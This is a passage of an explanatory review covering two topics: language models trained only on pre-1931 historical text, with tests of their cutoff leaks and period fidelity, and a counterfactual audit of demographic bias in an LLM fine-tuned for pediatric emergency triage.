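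Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors at the time often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, keeping the others for testing. Experts read four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from the period, and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the period text 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model 30%, and the two unmodified models 14% between them. If the experts had been unable to tell the fine-tuned answers from the real ones, they would have picked both about equally often.

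The classifier and the experts judged different fine-tuned models. The one the experts judged was trained on about a tenth as many examples, so more data might have narrowed the gap. An earlier attempt, in which experts judged one answer at a time, produced only moderate agreement. The experts found it hard to decide, for instance, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

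Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues did this for historical linguistics, training small models on text from separate periods. But small models write poorly. For example, continuations by GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters, matched the period's style but were less coherent than GPT-4o's.

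### A library that ends in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt, TypewriterLM, released in June 2026. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Harvard Library's digitised books make up 97.7% of the text. The rest includes books from the British Library, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

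A scan of an old book usually contains some modern text. Libraries stamp their books and add catalogue numbers and donors' names, and digitisation can leave web addresses in the files. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete these, along with publishers' addresses and editors' credits. They also built their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from the historical text. A tokenizer built from modern text gives common modern words their own tokens, so the model's vocabulary would have included some later words before training began.

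### Answers made from a source's own words

TypewriterLM also needed instruction tuning to hold a conversation. No instruction-tuning data exists from 1913, and answers written today, by people or by a chat model, would reintroduce modern views.

Removing modern facts from such answers isn't enough, because their wording also carries assumptions. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 1888 medical textbook, which states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver" of blood flow. Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960, and it doesn't imply, as the textbook does, that there is a single cause. Text written by a model can also pass on traits that no filter detects, as the experiments with owls and numbers showed.

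Luo and colleagues therefore based every answer on a passage from the period and restricted its vocabulary. A program accepted an answer only if

every word of the answer is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the source passage p, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Numbers had to come from the passage too. The program made small allowances for word endings and scanning errors, and discarded everything else. Suppose a passage blames cholera on the foul air of crowded courts. An answer could repeat that explanation in a shorter form, but it couldn't mention bacteria unless the passage did.

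The rule restricts an answer's words but not its claims, so the vocabulary check alone would not catch an answer that reversed its source's argument. For example, a passage arguing that women should not vote contains every word needed to argue that they should. Answers that follow their source closely will rarely reverse its argument.

Modern models still helped make both sets of training data. For the smaller set, a model judge ranked candidate answers, Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each of the best 1,000, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the period. One version adds 30 longer dialogues, half from period texts such as catechisms and half from parliamentary debates. For the larger set, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM on the 1,000 pairs so that it could write questions itself. A model judge then removed incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860. Modern models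 thus influenced which questions and period answers the model learned from. If the judges selected for answers that sound like a helpful chatbot's, such answers would be overrepresented in the training data, even though their wording came from old books.

Modern influence was more direct in Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) first fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used preference tuning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally trained the model on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that a modern judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in listicles after this kind of training.

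### Surprise at later events

To check whether TypewriterLM's cutoff held, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They gave the model a sentence describing each event and its year, and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability of the sentence) / length of the sentence in bytes

where a byte is one letter or space in plain English. A model that has read about an event should find its description easier to predict, which gives a lower score. The TypewriterLM base model averaged 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. That is like giving each correct letter a probability of 42% before the cutoff and 33% after it. Llama 3.1 8B, which had modern training data, showed no such rise, so the later events were not simply harder to predict.

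A second test asked the models to explain each event and give its year. Luo and colleagues used only the 1,744 questions that a Gemini model had answered correctly, and the same model judged the answers. The higher percentage in the table counts answers with some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the lower one counts only those that also gave the right year. The figures are for versions trained to answer questions, except those for TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

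| Model | Cutoff | Surprise, before / after | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 / 1.62 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.32 / 1.87 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 / 2.19 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 / 1.96 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence that the models saw no later text. TypewriterLM could explain and date only 6.2% of the earlier events, most of which its library must have covered, so its training text could also have covered many later events that it didn't recall in this test. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events and almost no earlier ones, and Luo and colleagues report that a model from the same project produced the modern phrase "Digitized by Google".

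In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) investigated a different weakness of the surprise test, using models of classical Chinese. Liu trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840, and tested it on court annals that historians compiled in 1914–27. The ratio of the model's surprise to that of a modern model on the same text was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. For other modern models, the factor was about 1.

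But the rise was gradual and began before 1840. Most of the model's material on the ruling Qing dynasty came from court chronicles that end in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training data of a smaller model, the factor fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the difference began in the 1820s, where the added records start. The test therefore measures how well the training data covers the sources behind the test text, not the exact year in which a model's knowledge ends. None of the tests on the model revealed the small amounts of later text in its training data. Liu found these by searching the cleaned collection, which contained at least four books that were probably written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

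### Wrong dates

Underwood and colleagues (2025) considered training only on old books the one method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. That guarantee holds only if the texts are dated correctly. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM to periodicals that the catalogue dates by their first issue. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because its training data included later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a later volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. All volumes of that series had passed the date filter because the first appeared in 1789.

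Talkie has similar leaks, although Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents. One answer they print names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists several New Deal laws. They attribute it to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in the text but to the 13-billion-parameter version in the caption. They report that the larger model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In Luo and colleagues' test, the same model failed to explain and date any of 1,025 later events, which confirms that the test can miss real leaks.

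Göttlich and colleagues were more cautious about dates for Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, a forum thread started by iamwil (2025), Göttlich explains that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible. Using the latest date would help with periodicals whenever the catalogue gives a later date as well as the first one. Göttlich and colleagues write that their models reproduce a period's beliefs more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, but they give no figures in their article, and Luo and colleagues did not test Ranke-4B. One clear advantage of a family of models is that a historian can put the same question to versions with different cutoffs and see whether the answer changes.

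In Liu's first attempt, the books had no publication dates, so a program assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This misdated some books. For example, the program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection had very little text from after 1644 but still contained twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign, which started in 1851. For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted most of the books by date, using their titles, catalogue categories and opening lines. It supplied only labels, so none of its own text entered the training data.

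### What the cutoff costs in ability

Models trained only on historical text are much less capable than modern ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly and Talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model a little over half TypewriterLM's size, answered 77.4%. Guessing would give about 25%.

Part of the difference comes from the tests' modern language. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, TypewriterLM scored 36.2% and Qwen3-4B 66.2% on questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. Claude then rewrote a sample of the questions in older prose, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM scored 40.0% and Qwen3-4B 54.0%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 14.

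Levine and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but its lead on tests of knowledge roughly halved when they removed questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood. They attribute much of the remaining difference to bad scans and to the range of subjects in old books. They found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which would defeat the purpose of the cutoff.

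### Recognising period text and writing it

*Chronologic*, published in September 2026, tests how well models represent particular English-speaking writers and readers between 1831 and 1930. It has 866 questions, which draw on 187 texts, and each question specifies a context. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians. A wrong option, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both are authentic period views, so a model that could only imitate the style of the period would not be able to choose between them.

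Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The likelihood score is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the real answer a higher probability than any wrong one. For the free-writing score, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with real and wrong answers.

| Scoring | Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
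|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Talkie-1930, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Likelihood | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Likelihood | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Free writing | Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free writing | GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Free writing | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
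| Free writing | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie had the best likelihood score in every category. The comparison with its modern twin is good evidence that the historical text produced this lead, since the two models otherwise differ little. But Talkie was the only historical model in the test trained from scratch, and fine-tuning brought the small Qwen model close to it at filling gaps. The likelihood score also depends heavily on style. The modern models often scored below chance because they assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the real one.

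The commercial models were much better at free writing. Part of Talkie's deficit comes from following instructions poorly rather than from a lack of knowledge about the period. Its base model was the best at recognising the right text for a gap, but its chat version could almost never write the right text itself. OpenAI's newer models were also better than Talkie at matching a particular decade, although Talkie did better than GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, a classifier dated GPT-6 Astra's answers four years too late and Talkie's almost 13 years too late.

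The commercial models still show a recognisable bias, exaggerating whatever seems most foreign about the past. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are excessively pious. A student who asks such a model what Victorians thought could easily get a caricature. On a scale where real period answers average 90, the best model scored 71.7 for writing in context.

For research, the probability a model assigns to a passage may matter more than the answers it generates. One good answer doesn't show how common an opinion was, but a model with accurate probabilities could help researchers estimate this. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and checking how its probability changes with the date, country or type of book. They don't think any model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

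### The people who wrote the books

Even with a perfect cutoff, a historical model would have the biases of its period, which a historian usually wants. But the proportions of those biases would depend on which books people published and which ones libraries kept and scanned. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from one American university's collection, and most dates from the nineteenth century. Luo and colleagues also dropped books with poor transcriptions, which probably removed more cheap or badly printed books than well-made ones. Göttlich and colleagues report Ahmad's argument that such models are never neutral, because they reproduce inequalities in which archives survived, which ones libraries digitised and which languages dominate.

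The historian Benjamin Breen saw some of these effects in Talkie. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Breen, 2026), he describes asking 100 copies of the model what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and one answer to a question about the current president was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. When Breen asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home, they overwhelmingly described themselves as male, and often said they lived in London and had occupations such as physician, journalist or gentleman.

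The instruction data contributed to this. Breen thinks the base model knows the 1920s well, but that the etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides in that data, one of them from 1859, made the chat version sound late Victorian. Data from the right period can therefore also introduce a bias, in this case towards the manners of people who bought etiquette books.

Historical models can also produce text that modern readers find offensive, and Luo and colleagues plan to add safety guardrails to future releases. If the guardrails involve further training, a historian studying prejudice would need the model as it was before that training.

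Values from after the cutoff are also harder to detect than facts. A date or a president's name is easy to check, but Luo and colleagues point out that detecting later social attitudes requires eliciting specific answers and judging each one. The best available standard for judging them is other period writing, which has the same gaps as the training data. The *Chronologic* benchmark also relies mostly on published texts, which Underwood and colleagues acknowledge over-represent the elite. A model could therefore do well on it and still misrepresent an English shopkeeper of 1850. Trial records are closer to how such people spoke, but Old Bailey records make up only 0.07% of TypewriterLM's training text.

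## Testing a hospital triage model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can't check a historical model by asking people from 1850 whether it has their opinions right. A model that sorts hospital patients by urgency is easier to test, because some details about a patient shouldn't affect the answer. In *paired counterfactual testing*, a researcher gives a model the same case with and without such a detail and compares the two answers.

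In October 2026, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues tested ten open models this way, including one they had fine-tuned (*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*). The fine-tuned model changed its answers about a third as often as its starting model did. Fine-tuning clearly reduced the measured bias, but the reason is less clear.

### How the triage model was made

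The models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index, which American emergency departments use to decide who needs care first. Level 1 means a patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 means high risk. The other levels are for stable patients and depend on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, they will probably need. Level 3 means at least two, level 4 means one, and level 5 means none.

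The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had fine-tuned it for an earlier paper, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), using records from one children's hospital. Qwen2.5-7B itself wrote short summaries of 117,247 visits, and the fine-tuned model learned to predict the level a nurse had assigned. The training data also included 245 example cases based on the index's handbook. The researchers trained the model using QLoRA at rank 16 and a single random seed.

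On test cases from the same hospital, the model's disagreement with the nurses fell from 51.70% to 25.85% after fine-tuning. The model may not be able to do much better with these labels, because physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the nurse in only 74.

### One case and four added phrases

For the audit, the researchers took 352 of the hospital's cases and wrote 39 phrases about race, language, insurance, housing and other circumstances. They added one phrase at a time below the summary, under the heading "Additional Patient Context". The prompt told the models to judge only the clinical facts and listed most of these subjects as invalid reasons for a decision. For each test, the researchers calculated

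shift = level with the phrase − level without it

A positive shift (*undertriage*) means the phrase made the rating less urgent, and a negative shift (*overtriage*) means it made the rating more urgent. In this invented example, a six-year-old with fever and stomach pain gets level 3 when the prompt contains only the summary.

| Added phrase | Level | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0 |
| Commercial insurance | 4 | +1 |
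| Requires an interpreter | 2 | −1 |
| Homeless | 3 | 0 |

Two of the four answers changed, but in opposite directions, so the average shift is zero. The audit therefore reports each direction separately. Undertriage is usually the more dangerous error, because a sick child may wait too long.

### Answers that change by themselves

Aljohani and colleagues checked whether each model answered identical prompts consistently by running the same test set five times, with settings meant to remove randomness. Qwen2.5-7B and its fine-tuned version gave the same answers every time. MedGemma-4B-PT, a small medical model from Google, gave the same answer all five times in only 3.72% of cases. The researchers left it out of the bias tests because its random changes would have looked like bias.

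In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this rate of spontaneous change the instability floor. They found floors from 2.5% to 23.7% in six models at default settings. A fixed allowance for randomness would therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, uses a fixed allowance of 5%.

Comparing the rate of changed answers with the floor isn't enough either. If a model makes a yes-or-no decision with probability p of "yes", two identical runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When a phrase changes that probability from p to q, the expected rate of changed answers is

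average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Random variation can easily hide a real bias, such as a phrase that raises the chance of "yes" by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

The audit has the opposite problem because its settings removed most randomness. The model always gives its most probable answer, so a phrase that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the output every time. The rate of changed answers therefore depends partly on how many cases are close calls. Fine-tuning may have left Qwen with fewer close calls, which would lower the rate even if the phrases still influenced its probabilities.

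### Before and after fine-tuning

The table shows the overall results for the two Qwen models and two of the least stable models. The latter two are GPT-OSS-120B, a general model from OpenAI, and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google.

| Model | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 5.27% | 3.94% | 1.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.02% | 11.50% | 4.53% |
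| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.75% | 20.34% | 20.41% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 41.18% | 31.92% | 9.26% |

Neither medical training nor larger size made a model reliably stable. MedGemma-27B-IT changed the child's triage level by more than one level in 29.66% of tests where the added phrase concerned race or language.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The phrase-by-phrase results average 6.0% for the fine-tuned model and 19.7% for its starting model, somewhat above the overall rates, though both sets of figures show a reduction of about two thirds. Another medical model, MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, has an overall rate of 17.29% but rates above 70% for social and demographic phrases. Those phrases alone would give an overall rate of at least 27%, so at least one of the figures for this model must be wrong.

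A change in answers after adding a phrase also doesn't show unequal treatment, since even adding the word "English" changed 19.03% of the starting model's answers. A better measure compares the effects of two phrases about the same attribute. For each phrase, the next table gives the percentage of answers that became less urgent minus the percentage that became more urgent, calculated from the published results. The gap is the first phrase's value minus the second's.

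| Phrases compared | Starting model | Gap | Fine-tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English / needs an interpreter | +9.4 / −8.2 | 17.6 | +2.9 / +2.0 | 0.9 |
| High-income / low-income area | +12.8 / −5.4 | 18.2 | +2.8 / −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Stable housing / homeless | +17.6 / −13.1 | 30.7 | +2.3 / −1.4 | 3.7 |
| Commercial insurance / uninsured | +17.1 / +9.4 | 7.7 | +6.8 / +2.3 | 4.5 |
| White / Black | +1.7 / +2.0 | −0.3 | +2.0 / +0.9 | 1.1 |

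Fine-tuning shrank the gaps for language, income and housing by more than 80%, and the gap for insurance by about 40%. The starting model had almost no gap between Black and White children, although naming a race changed 16–21% of its answers. Fine-tuning cut those changes to 3–5%, but that drop is a poor measure of whether the model treats the two groups equally.

The bias that remains after fine-tuning resembles the original. Both models tend to rate children as less urgent when the phrase describes a better-off family. Across the 15 phrases about race, language and living conditions, the average size of the imbalance fell from 7.6 to 2.1 points, and the two models' imbalances correlated at about 0.77. This similarity is consistent with the fine-tuned model inheriting the bias, but doesn't prove it.

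Fine-tuning made at least one harmful response more common. When the phrase described a busy night or weekend, the fine-tuned model lowered the child's urgency in 10.51% of cases, compared with 7.10% for the starting model.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A model that put every child at level 3 would get a perfect score on this test because its answers would never change. MedLLaMA2-7B, another medical model, is a less extreme example. Phrases about race and language changed only 10.5% of its answers, about half the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. But in the earlier paper, Aljohani and colleagues found that it disagreed with the nurses on 83% of the summaries, almost always by rating a child as more urgent than the nurses had.

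The fine-tuned Qwen model is much more accurate than that, and it still responds to added information about serious symptoms. When Aljohani and colleagues added that a child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, while the starting model did so in 85.80% of cases. For severe pain, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in 89.77% of cases and the starting model in 63.92%.

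The fine-tuned model may still have learned to rely on the summary and disregard the "Additional Patient Context" block. It was trained to predict a level from a summary, and the description of the training data doesn't mention such a block. The seizure test doesn't rule this out, because the researchers don't say where in the prompt they put the clinical findings. Even if they used the same block, a seizure is a far stronger signal than most facts that should affect a child's level.

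The ambulance results raise some concern. An ambulance crew notifying the hospital before arriving may be a sign of real danger, and the prompt didn't list it as an invalid reason. When a phrase mentioned this notification, the starting model raised the urgency in 27.56% of cases, while the fine-tuned model raised it in only 4.26% and lowered it in 6.25%. The fine-tuned model may have been right to raise the urgency less often, if the summaries already contained what mattered, or it may have been ignoring useful information.

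The fine-tuned model kept about 96% of its answers on the audit's second dataset, a set of 245 handbook-style cases that the researchers describe as external. But these are apparently the same 245 cases they used in training, so the result doesn't settle the question.

### Disparities in the nurses' labels

A model that agrees with nurses can still be wrong, because the nurses' own triage levels can be wrong. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers about a million visits to 21 emergency departments in California. Judged by what happened during each visit, only 34.1% of the levels nurses assigned were correct. Undertriage was more common for Asian, Black and Hispanic children than for White children.

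The pattern differs between hospitals, so a researcher can't assume that the labels at one have the biases found at another. Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, counted a child as undertriaged if a nurse assigned level 4 or 5 but the child was later admitted or needed treatment such as oxygen or intravenous medication. At their hospital, the odds of undertriage were about twice as high for White children as for Black children. The odds were 1.6 times as high when families preferred Spanish.

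Paired testing could miss such a bias. Suppose nurses underestimate how ill children are when their parents speak little English, and also write shorter histories for these children. A model trained on the nurses' labels could learn to treat short histories as less urgent. It would then assign these children the wrong triage level, but adding "requires an interpreter" to a summary would not change that level, because the model is responding to the length of the history.

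A model can also learn a bias from its labels that paired testing does detect. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to copy triage decisions and tested it on admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital, changing only the patient's sex. According to *EQUITRIAGE*, the same case received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

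The French researchers treat this difference as a measure of the nurses' bias, which assumes that the model didn't inherit it from pretraining. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues report evidence that supports this assumption. The difference was smaller for more experienced nurses, and a stereotype inherited from pretraining would probably not vary with a nurse's experience. Testing the model on the same pairs before fine-tuning would check the assumption more directly. The October audit didn't test sex, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned Qwen model has a similar bias.

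### Checks that only need more prompts

A researcher can start by giving the custom model and its starting model the same test, as Aljohani and colleagues did, but both models should give their answers in the same way. Aljohani and colleagues report choosing the fine-tuned model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the five triage levels. If the starting model wrote out its answers instead, part of the difference in results could come from how the answers were collected.

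The researcher should then repeat unchanged prompts at the settings the study will use. Small technical changes can alter a model's recommendations, so a test of one setup is weak evidence about another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran Google's Gemma 3 12B locally with compressed weights and through an online service at higher precision. The online version recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, though the two setups also differed in software and prompt format.

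The next step is to insert a meaningless phrase, such as "Registration form: blue", in the same place as the real ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues include this kind of control in their design. If the phrase changes 15% of the starting model's answers and 4% of the custom model's, most of the apparent reduction in bias is because the custom model is less sensitive to extra text.

To test for unequal treatment, the researcher can compare two real phrases directly and count how often the model assigns a more urgent level with each. Suppose the answers for "English" and "requires an interpreter" differ in 12 of 352 cases, and the model assigns the less urgent level with the interpreter phrase in 10 of those 12. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, can miss a bias that raises urgency in some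 cases and lowers it equally often in others, so the researcher should also read the cases that changed.

The wording needs to vary too. When Young and Matthews used names to suggest race and sex, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name for White men, they could have reported a racial difference that a second name would not have reproduced.

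Moving information between the summary and the added block would show whether the fine-tuned triage model disregards the block. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the model learned which facts matter | If the model disregards the block |
|---|---|---|
| A moderately important symptom in the block | The level often changes | The level rarely changes |
| The same symptom in the summary | The level often changes | The level often changes |
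| A phrase about insurance in the summary | The level rarely changes | The level may change as often as in the starting model |

### Checks that need more training runs

The fine-tuned Qwen model was trained with one random seed, and in the swap experiment, changing only the seed reversed some cognitive biases. Training several copies with different seeds would show how much the 5.27% varies. The five repeated runs agreed exactly, but they all used the same trained weights, so they don't measure this variation.

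A control model would show whether the reduction in bias came from learning triage. The researcher could fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the same number of product reviews, each labelled with one to five stars, and then give it the triage test. If phrases about patients also changed few of this model's answers, practice at rating short texts from 1 to 5 might explain much of the effect. The researcher would also need to check the control model's accuracy, because its answers might be stable only because it gives every child the same level.

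Fine-tuning a second starting model on the hospital data would help locate the source of the remaining bias, by the same logic as the swap experiment. For example, if both custom models lowered urgency for commercially insured children by about the same amount, the hospital data would be the more likely source. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in the earlier paper, with almost the same accuracy, but the audit covers only its original version. A model from another family would be a better second model, because the two Qwen models probably share much of their pretraining data.

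### Outcomes by group

None of these checks can detect a bias that the custom model learned from the nurses through clues in the summaries. Detecting it requires a standard other than the nurses' labels, and records of which group each child belongs to. Among the children who later needed urgent treatment, the researcher could calculate the percentage in each group that the model had placed at level 4 or 5. The same percentages for the starting model and the nurses would show whether fine-tuning had reduced the disparity or copied it.

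Later treatment is an imperfect standard because doctors' decisions can be biased too. In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage scores than White patients but more intensive evaluations from physicians. This could mean that nurses had underestimated their needs, but doesn't prove it. Physicians who review the records without knowing a patient's race, language or insurance would provide a second standard. Researchers could also use these physicians' judgements to correct the model's average for each group, as with simulated surveys.

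The audit's 352 cases would be too few for this comparison. If 7.4% of children were undertriaged, as in the California study, the test set would include about 26 undertriaged children. A group that made up a fifth of the patients would have about five, so the results for one or two children could change whether the model looked fair.
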